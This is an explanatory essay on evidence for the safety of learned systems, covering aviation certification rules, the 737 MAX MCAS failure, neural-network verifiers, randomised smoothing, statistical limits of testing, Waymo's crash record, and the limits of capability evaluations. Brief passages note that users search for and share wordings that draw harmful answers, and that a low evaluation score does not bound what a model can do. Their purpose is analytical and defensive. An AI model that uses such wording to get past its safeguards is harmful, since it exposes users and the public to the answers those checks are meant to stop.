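Dmitriev and colleagues' data requirements for the sign reader specified images from three airports, in four kinds of weather, at four times of day, and in three bands each of distance, camera height and sideways offset, which makes 1,296 combinations. They labelled each image with the requirements it met, so a reviewer can look up, for example, how many images show fog at dawn in Boston. This replaces part of the tracing that fails for weights. Like any specification, the requirements can have gaps. The four times of day are morning, afternoon, dawn and dusk, so a data set could meet every requirement without any images taken at night.

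Step 4 provides evidence of generalisation, meaning that the model performs about as well on new inputs as on the ones it learned from. Suppose a network misreads 1 percent of 10,000 test images. If the images are a random sample of the conditions the aircraft will meet, and are independent of one another, the true error rate is below about 1.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. Both conditions are hard to meet. Successive frames of a video are almost identical, so 10,000 frames from a few landings provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent images. Even an accurate error rate per image does not give the rate of dangerous failures per flight hour, which also depends on the rest of the aircraft.

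### A trial on real runways

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tried the W-shaped process with Daedalean on a camera system that finds the runway for a small aeroplane, as a backup for GPS. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022) gives the company's account. In March 2021, two flights in Florida with FAA staff on board tested the system on eighteen approaches. These included steep descents, sharp rolls and poor daylight, and some of the runways were not in the training data. The system spotted one of those runways from almost 5 km away.

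Daedalean says that the system performed well and that the W-shaped process can support a thorough safety assessment. But the company was judging its own product, and eighteen approaches are far too few to estimate a failure rate. The trial was more useful as practice for the FAA, which could see what the evidence for a learned component looks like before it had to decide about anything more dangerous. No rule requires aircraft to carry the equipment used in the trial.

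### The rules so far

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, covering assurance, human factors and ethics. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says they apply to Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work alongside them. These levels are based on how much authority a system has, unlike the lettered levels in DO-178C, which are based on how much harm a failure would do. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

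EASA's first rules will limit how critical an AI system may be and will not permit learning in service, the agency told the trade publisher Halldale for *Navigating the Runway*. Developers will have to retrain a model on the ground, introduce the new version as a controlled change, and monitor it for falling performance. The evidence will therefore apply to a fixed version of the program. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance on more ambitious systems, including Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

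The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose decision-making nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use, and that AI should meet the same standards as everything else on board. EASA also insists that safety expectations cannot fall, but it asks for an explanation that fits the situation, not a full account of how the model reaches each output. The two positions conflict if "the same standards" means the same evidence. No known method would let a large network satisfy DO-178C's tracing objectives, so the pilots' demand, read literally, would keep such networks out of any role above Level D.

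A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American body SAE International is writing the industry's own standard, ARP6983/ED-324. According to their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition would cover only supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers, and only models that stay fixed in service. Developers could not use it for anything above Level C. The limit to supervised learning would exclude most of today's general-purpose models, even for a modest task, because their training usually includes some reinforcement learning.

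The presentation also describes a deployed model as software like any other, and therefore as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This is hard to reconcile with its other idea, that safety in machine learning depends on performance thresholds and accepting some errors. An autopilot that gave a wrong command for one valid input in a hundred would have a bug under DO-178C, while a sign reader that was wrong that often might meet its requirement. The safety engineers for the whole aircraft would then have to allow for a known rate of wrong answers from software, which they never had to do under DO-178C.

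The committee has been slow to agree. It started in 2019, and its first ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments. The target for publication was June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft due at the end of December, with a report on reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan, not a set of requirements. It treats "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, as a separate problem from "learning" AI, which continues to change. It also proposes starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards where possible. Regulators may approve some products before general rules exist, since they can set special conditions for a single product. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that the head of EASA's AI programme thought a system for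 spotting other aircraft might be certified in early 2026.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

All these limits on criticality rely on engineers putting each failure in the right category. Boeing failed to do this for the 737 MAX, even though the plane's software contained no machine learning and went through the established process.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. MCAS used only one angle sensor, although the aircraft had two.

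Boeing classed an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software in normal flight as "major". It assumed pilots would notice the nose dropping and correct it within seconds by using the trim switches or cutting power to the tail's motor. The NTSB examined this assumption in 2019. The simulator sessions Boeing used to support it reproduced the uncommanded tail movement, but not the false sensor reading that would cause it. The test pilots therefore didn't experience the other effects of such a reading, which include a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. A US House committee later reported that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had found the result catastrophic.

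In October 2018 a false reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew countered it more than 20 times, and each time it started again. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019 another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157.

In both crashes, MCAS did what its requirements called for. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single faults would have prohibited a design that relied on one sensor. Boeing chose the wrong category, so the rule never applied, and the FAA, which had delegated much of the assessment to Boeing's own staff, did not correct the error. This fits the pattern that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, except for one fault that verification should have caught. Boeing's requirements called for an alert on every MAX when the two angle sensors disagreed, but the software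 linked the alert to an optional display, so it didn't work on most of the aircraft. Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash.

Before the MAX returned to service in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to act only once each time the angle becomes too steep. The draft standard for learned software depends on the same kind of judgement that Boeing got wrong, about how well the crew can handle a failure. A learned function will qualify if its makers class its worst failure as major, and neither code coverage nor learning assurance is designed to reveal a mistake in that judgement.

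## Mathematical proof about neural networks

Testing checks a network on some inputs, whereas a proof establishes that the output has a certain property for every input in a stated set, even an infinite one. For example, a proof might show that a collision-avoidance network never indicates that the way is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead. Programs called verifiers search for such proofs automatically. A verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input that violates it) or stops without an answer. A proof doesn't require anyone to understand the individual weights, so it might supply some of the evidence that aviation's tracing objectives cannot.

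### A network with two units

Suppose a network has a single input x between −1 and 1. One unit computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. Engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method tracks the range of each value. Each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method treats the units as independent. Both could equal 1 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

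Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem:

- If x is zero or more, the units give x and 0, so the output lies between 0 and 1.
- If x is zero or less, they give 0 and −x, so the output again lies between 0 and 1.

The two cases cover every input, which proves that the output never exceeds 1.

Units that compute max(0, something) are called ReLUs and are very common. A ReLU is undecided if its input could be either positive or negative. Once a verifier has decided every ReLU, the network reduces to a weighted sum, and standard methods can find its exact maximum. In the example, one split decides both units. In a larger network, the units depend on different combinations of inputs, so deciding one may leave the others undecided. Each split can then double the number of cases. Ten undecided units can produce 1,024 cases, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

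### Collision avoidance in 2017

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. It also introduced a verifier that often avoids checking most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Earlier tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" (2017) reports tests of a proof method on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid others. The system's developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and were exploring whether 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes could replace the table. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers as input: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both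 aircraft. It scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

To delay splitting, Reluplex lets some units temporarily break the max(0, x) rule while it searches for a counterexample, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to decide all the others.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
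|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear" scores well when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| "Clear" is never the worst option in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| The advice is never "clear" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| The advice is "strong right" when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
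| The advice is never a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| After "weak left", with a large height difference, the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

Three other properties, each for one network, also held.

The 35 failures in the second row were harmless. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the property was at fault. A verifier cannot tell whether the fault is in the network or the property. Deciding that is part of validation. The counterexample in the last row was a real disagreement with the original table, and simulations had shown it too. The researchers planned to correct it by retraining, but the retrained network would need new proofs.

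These results also don't show that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other. That would require a further proof about how the aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

### What verifiers could do by 2026

Newer verifiers get tighter bounds by keeping track of x. When x is between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never rises above the line (1 + x)/2, and max(0, −x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when the two lines are added, leaving exactly 1, which proves the example's property without a split. The best tools use graphics processors to carry such lines through every layer, and they split only when the resulting bound is too loose.

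*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between these tools. Eleven teams submitted tools, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

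That percentage overstates performance, partly because nearly a third of the problems concern tiny sentence classifiers. Without those problems, it falls to 91 percent. The competing teams also vote on which sets of problems count, and the winning team proposed several of the sets. The results for individual sets are more informative than the overall percentage.

| Task | Weights and other parameters per network | Solved by the winner | Of these, proofs |
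|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 | 0 |
| Classifying small images into 100 kinds | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 |
| Classifying large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 |
| Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 | 123 |

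ACAS Xu is now easy. Three tools solved every case within the limit of 116 seconds, and the winner often needed only about two.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. The tools could handle VGG-16, an older network with 138 million parameters, partly because some of the properties let only a few pixels change. They did worse on two transformers less than a thousandth of its size. Transformers are the type of network behind large language models, and their calculations are harder to bound than ReLUs. These two have two or three layers and classify about 60 percent of unaltered images correctly. The property to be proved was that changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range could not alter the network's answer. The people who set these problems had removed the easiest ones, so the winner would have done better on an ordinary selection of images.

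The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, and the organisers gave it full marks. But the problem-setters had removed images for which they could find a counterexample, so these problems would rarely reveal that a tool had wrongly answered "proved". ACT gave incorrect answers to ten problems elsewhere in the contest, so its result needs confirming.

Verifiers are software and can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner's only error was on a set designed to test verifiers with hidden counterexamples. The organisers can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but they do not yet require proofs in a form that another program could check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds at every step, so an output very close to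 a limit may fall on either side of it. Katz and colleagues could not guarantee that their own results were free of rounding errors.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a statistical guarantee for networks of any size or design. To classify an image, it works as follows.

1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
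2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Return the most common answer.
4. Use the counts to calculate how much the image could change without changing that answer.

The guarantee applies to this whole procedure and not to the original network. It works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most copies still get the same answer. Suppose the most common answer has a probability of at least p_A, and no other answer has a probability above p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same for any change smaller than

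R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R is about 0.64. A change of size 1 could turn one black pixel fully bright, or alter 1,000 values by 8 steps each out of 255. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

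The computing load comes from estimating the probabilities. Suppose σ is 0.5 and all of 100 noisy copies get the same answer. With 99.9 percent confidence, p_A is then at least 0.933, which gives a radius of about 0.75. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is about 1.9, so a thousand times as much computing increases the radius about two and a half times. Certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs according to *LipNeXt* (2026), and tens or hundreds of thousands according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). A car that certified 30 camera images a second at 10,000 runs each would need 300,000 runs a second. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a speed-up of nearly ten times, which would still leave more than 30,000 runs a second.

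Smoothing also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier labeled 67 percent of images correctly, and 49 percent were both labeled correctly and certified to a radius of 0.5. With enough noise for a radius of 3, those figures fell to 44 and 12 percent.

Certificates can also be wrong. *LipNeXt* reports that this typically happens less than 0.1 percent of the time, and calls even that rate unsuitable for security-critical uses. This seems too strict as a general rule, since aviation's limits on failure are also probabilities. But an error rate of one certificate in a thousand is poor support for a claim of one failure in a billion flight hours.

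*LipNeXt* instead describes networks designed so that their outputs cannot change faster than a known rate. If no score can change by more than the image does, and the top score leads the next by 1, then any change to the image smaller than 0.5 leaves the answer the same. This approach involves no sampling, and the paper extends it to models with a billion parameters. Scale may therefore be the easier limit to overcome, at least for this kind of property.

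### Properties that nobody can write down

A more serious limit is the need for a precise specification. Every ACAS Xu input is a physical quantity, so engineers can define "directly ahead" in numbers. In another set of contest problems, networks predict how to run an electricity grid, and the properties come from physics and equipment limits, such as the rule that the power at each junction must balance. The winning verifier solved 68 of those 69 problems.

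Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels that way, so researchers prove a substitute called local robustness: the network gives the same answer for every image very close to a given one. The contest includes a small object detector, for which the property holds if at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object after any small change to a given image.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that each such guarantee covers only one input and small changes to it. A proof about one photograph of a woman crossing the road shows nothing about another taken a second later, because many pixels will have changed in brightness by far more than 1/255. The proof also doesn't show that the original answer was right. If the detector misses her, a robustness proof can guarantee that it will also miss her in every nearly identical image. *Position: Certified Robustness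 Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) warns in its title against reading too much into such certificates.

Language is harder still, as the contest's sentence classifiers show. Some detect when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and others deal with medical queries. A language model turned several versions of each sentence into points, each a list of 30 numbers. The property is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those points. It was false for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but some of the counterexamples may be lists of numbers that no sentence would produce. Other rephrasings of a sentence may also lie outside its box.

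Even a perfect result would show only that the classifier recognises a type of question. It is much harder to prove that advice is harmless, because that depends on who reads the advice and what happens when they follow it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

One response is to model those consequences too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability that it causes a specified harm. The proposal depends on three premises.

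1. People can build a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. It should include every effect that matters to the safety specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.
2. They can write a safety specification that says which outcomes in that model are unacceptable.
3. A verifier can prove that the system meets the specification in the model, or put a reliable limit on the probability that it does not.

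Verifiers can already prove properties of small neural network controllers. In one set of problems from the 2026 contest, a network controls a simulated quadrotor drone. The world model is another small network, trained to approximate how the drone moves in two dimensions. The specification is a mathematical condition for the controller to keep the drone stable within a given region. The winning verifier solved all 80 problems, proving that the condition held in 68 and finding counterexamples in the other 12. However, the proofs apply only to the approximate model, and a real drone will not move exactly as that model predicts.

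Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, disputes the premise that people can build an adequate world model. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules from which a verifier could derive guarantees. Even with such rules, he adds, measuring the starting conditions accurately enough would be very hard. He says engineers have known about these limits for decades, and is puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

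Dalrymple and colleagues' definition partly answers this objection, because the model of the world only has to be detailed enough for the specification and the intended use, not complete. A model can also allow for uncertainty. If engineers don't know how strong the wind will be, they can prove that the drone stays stable in any wind up to a generous limit.

This reply works only for effects that somebody thought to include, and the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did not think to include twisting. A world model can also be so cautious that no useful action passes. Both problems are manageable for a drone, because engineers have a fair idea of which forces matter. They are much worse for a general-purpose model that advises millions of people, because its world model would have to include how those people behave.

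Biology is another difficult case. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Zac Hatfield-Dodds discusses proposals that would need proofs about living things. He says they would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Supporters can reply that AI will make modelling and proof easier. This may well be true of finding proofs, because a computer can check each attempt. AI helps less with the world model, because only observation can show that something is missing from it.

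### Proofs about code that AI writes

Much of this difficulty does not arise with computer programs, because a program's behaviour follows from its code and the rules of its programming language. An AI model can write a program along with a proof that it meets a specification. A separate program called a proof checker then tests every step and rejects any invalid proof, so engineers don't have to trust the model.

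Vibecheck, a verifier with AI-written code, came second in the verification contest. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool that runs Anthropic's models. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. But this is evidence from testing, because no entrant had to prove that their verifier was correct.

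A checked proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may leave out something important. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Somebody has to notice that the output must also contain the original items. If the model writes the specification as well, a person still has to judge whether the specification expresses what they want.

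The proof also covers only the program, not the model that wrote it. The same model could write a faulty program next time or give dangerous medical advice. An organisation that ran only programs with checked proofs would limit the damage from bad code, but it would need other evidence for everything else the model does. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, but says this is no substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks building such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

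The physicist Max Tegmark is more hopeful. In *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, he describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method converted the network into a Python program that does the same job. His team then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. If this worked for larger networks, engineers could replace some opaque models with programs they can read and prove correct.

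Tegmark calls this a toy example, and addition is an unusually favourable case because it has an exact specification. Verifying a program extracted from a pedestrian detector would still require a definition of a pedestrian. He nevertheless suggests that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without a quantitative limit on its danger, just as companies cannot sell drugs without one. But drug companies get their figures from clinical trials, which test a sample of people and are not mathematical proofs.

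## How much testing can show

A clinical trial can support an upper limit on how often a drug causes harm, even if no one knows how the drug works. Engineers can test a machine the same way by running it many times, counting the failures and calculating how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. The same short calculation shows how quickly the amount of testing grows as the target failure rate gets lower.

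### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who want 95 percent confidence choose n so that a system this bad would pass every trial at most 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Keeping that probability to 5 percent or less requires n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. The 95 percent means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would have about a 95 percent or greater chance of failing during those trials. It is not the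 probability that the system is safe, which also depends on what people knew before the test.

Showing through testing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies day and night would still take 340 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA, made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. They found that testers would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see a single failure. They then looked for ways around the problem.

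One way to shorten testing is to run it faster than real time. A program that acts once a day and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 1.3 years of testing. But flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, and Butler and Finelli thought that testing each input would take at least as long as handling it in use. Computers have since become much faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation now makes very long tests feasible, but point out that the doubt then shifts to the simulator and to whatever decides if each answer was right.

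Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining ones cause failures less often, so removing each one helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

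One way to make a system more reliable is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But different teams can make the same mistake, and some inputs are hard for everybody. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Measuring the rate of joint failures directly would take as long as testing a single program for the same level of reliability.

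Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing choices: set less demanding targets, or stop claiming to have measured such low failure rates by experiment. Some later writers concluded from this debate that there is a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini reject that reading of their work. The limit depends on the claim, the confidence required and how much testing somebody can pay for.

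### Road deaths

Road deaths are more common than catastrophic failures of aircraft software, so they should be easier to measure. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), used the American rate for 2013 of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles that would have to be driven without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

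That is the best case. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, rather than just show that it is below a limit, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car causes injuries no more often than human drivers do.

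### Starting with other evidence

The RAND calculation leaves out any prior reason to think a driverless car safe, and nobody should send one onto public roads without such a reason. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini's defence of the calculation, that its conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), which Strigini co-wrote, shows how much other evidence can help.

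Suppose engineers are 90 percent confident, before any road test, that their car's death rate is a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. They want to become 95 percent confident that it is at least no higher. Zhao and colleagues take the most pessimistic view that this belief allows. If the car meets its target it only just does so, and if it misses, it is barely worse than a human driver and therefore very hard to catch. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Driving n miles without a death multiplies them by about e^(n(p − ε)), where p is the human death rate and ε is the target, so

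n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of the RAND figure. But if the engineers start out only 10 percent confident, the odds begin at 1 to 9 and the car needs 476 million miles, well above the RAND figure.

In the favourable case, the road test only raises confidence from 90 to 95 percent, so the argument depends mostly on where the 90 percent came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simulation, the record of similar systems, and above all a simple safety system without machine learning that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by ordinary means. This is plausible for a car that has such a system, although stopping is not always safe and the safety system still has to detect the danger.

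A development method's track record is weaker evidence of safety than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has produced n safe systems in n attempts. For someone with no other knowledge, the probability that the next system is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh system still has a one in twelve chance of being unsafe, even if it closely resembles the others.

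Strong beliefs can also turn out to be wrong. Zhao and colleagues consider a fleet that has had 43 deaths and whose makers want to show that it is 20 percent safer than human drivers. The RAND method requires about 5 billion miles of driving. Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion, because so many deaths fit badly with the original belief that the car was a hundred times safer.

### Three premises that machine learning strains

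All these figures assume that the test conditions match real use, that the trials are independent and that the system does not change.

A system's failure rate depends on where it is used. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert one site's figure into another's. A pedestrian detector's failure rate can change even if it stays in one city and its weights stay the same, because clothing, vehicles and road layouts change. Evidence from the old conditions is still of some use. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old conditions can replace only about 120 in the new ones, even though adverse situations are rarer in the new conditions.

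Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, treat each decision by a car's safety monitor as one trial, but concede that the independence of these trials is "only approximate, at best". Successive decisions overlap, like the frames of a landing video, and rare conditions make the problem worse because they come in clusters. If a fleet drives millions of miles in a city where it snows on three days, every car meets the same three snowfalls, so the thousands of miles driven on those days are closer to three trials of driving in snow than to thousands.

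Failures are also hard to count. If the monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking to tell whether it prevented a crash or was a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad also show that if a log records how many failures occurred but not whether they were false alarms or missed dangers, even assessors who try to use it cautiously can end up too optimistic.

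**An unchanging system.** Developers often retrain learned components, and each new version is, strictly speaking, a new system that has driven no miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old version's record carries over to the new one. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim above, and engineers want to make the same claim for version B.

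| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles B must drive without a death |
|---|---|
| Certain | None |
| 99 percent | 19 million |
| 80 percent | 170 million |

The last figure is more than the 69 million that version A needed from scratch. The developer started with a 90 percent belief that version A had met a very strict target, but has only a weaker belief that version B is probably no worse than A. Arguing for B's safety independently could avoid the extra driving, but would require evidence about B. Because retraining can change any of a network's behaviour, 99 percent confidence is hard to justify without many new tests.

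### What Waymo's record can settle

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost as many as the RAND study's 275 million. The cars drove these miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with benchmarks for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas over the same period. It counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

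| Severity | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Implied crashes, Waymo against human benchmark | Rough 95 percent interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 82% | 841 | 185 against 1,026 | 79 to 84% |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | 78 against 435 | 78 to 86% |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 3 against 58 | 85 to 99% |

The first two columns of figures are Waymo's, and the last two are calculated from them. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crash count, not uncertainty in the human benchmark, so the real uncertainty is greater.

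The numbers are large enough to establish that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes with injuries or airbag deployments than the benchmark in these cities. The result for serious injuries is also hard to attribute to chance, but the estimate is based on about three crashes, and a few more would change it noticeably.

Reductions in deaths are harder to show because deaths are rare. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three in 270 million miles. A record with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the 95 percent standard, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's most severe category combines fatal crashes with serious injuries, so it cannot show a reduction in deaths alone. The national rate is also a doubtful comparison for city streets, where cars travel more slowly than on highways.

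Outside researchers have found smaller but still large reductions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same places. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall, but that its crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer crashes with pedestrians.

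These results apply to one service, whose cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The company has also changed its software over the years, so the record averages many versions and is weaker evidence about the current one. The average human driver is a modest standard, because the average includes drunk drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which 41 percent of fatal crashes involved alcohol.

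### Sampling the uses of a general-purpose model

Waymo knows what its cars are for, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no settled population of uses to sample from. The developer could collect 3 million typical requests and, if the model handled all of them safely, claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one typical request in a million goes wrong. Computers can run that many tests. But another program would have to grade the answers, and if it missed one bad answer in every hundred thousand requests, the missed failures alone would occur at ten times the rate the developer had claimed as a maximum.

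The claim would also be weaker than it sounds. A service that handles a billion requests a day could meet that limit and still give almost a thousand bad answers daily. People who want harmful answers do not choose their requests at random, and once one finds wording that works, others can copy it.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that random testing, robustness checks and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour give "very low confidence" in such models. Their conclusion is fair by the standards of aviation. The tests are still useful for finding faults, since a single harmful answer proves that the model can produce one.

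### A low score is not a limit on ability

Evaluations of what a model can do have an extra weakness because their results depend on the prompt. In 2022, researchers at Google tested their PaLM model on school mathematics problems. With the same weights, it solved about 18 percent when the examples in the prompt showed only answers, and about 57 percent when they also showed the reasoning. An evaluator who used only the first kind of prompt would have underestimated the model by about a factor of three.

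The way a model is tested matters most when a low score is supposed to be reassuring. If a model fails to plan a cyberattack, the evaluator has learned that it failed with the instructions, tools and time limits used in that test. Someone with better tools or more patience may later succeed with the same model. Trying hard to get the model's best performance narrows the gap between what the test finds and what the model can do, but no test can show that a better method does not exist.

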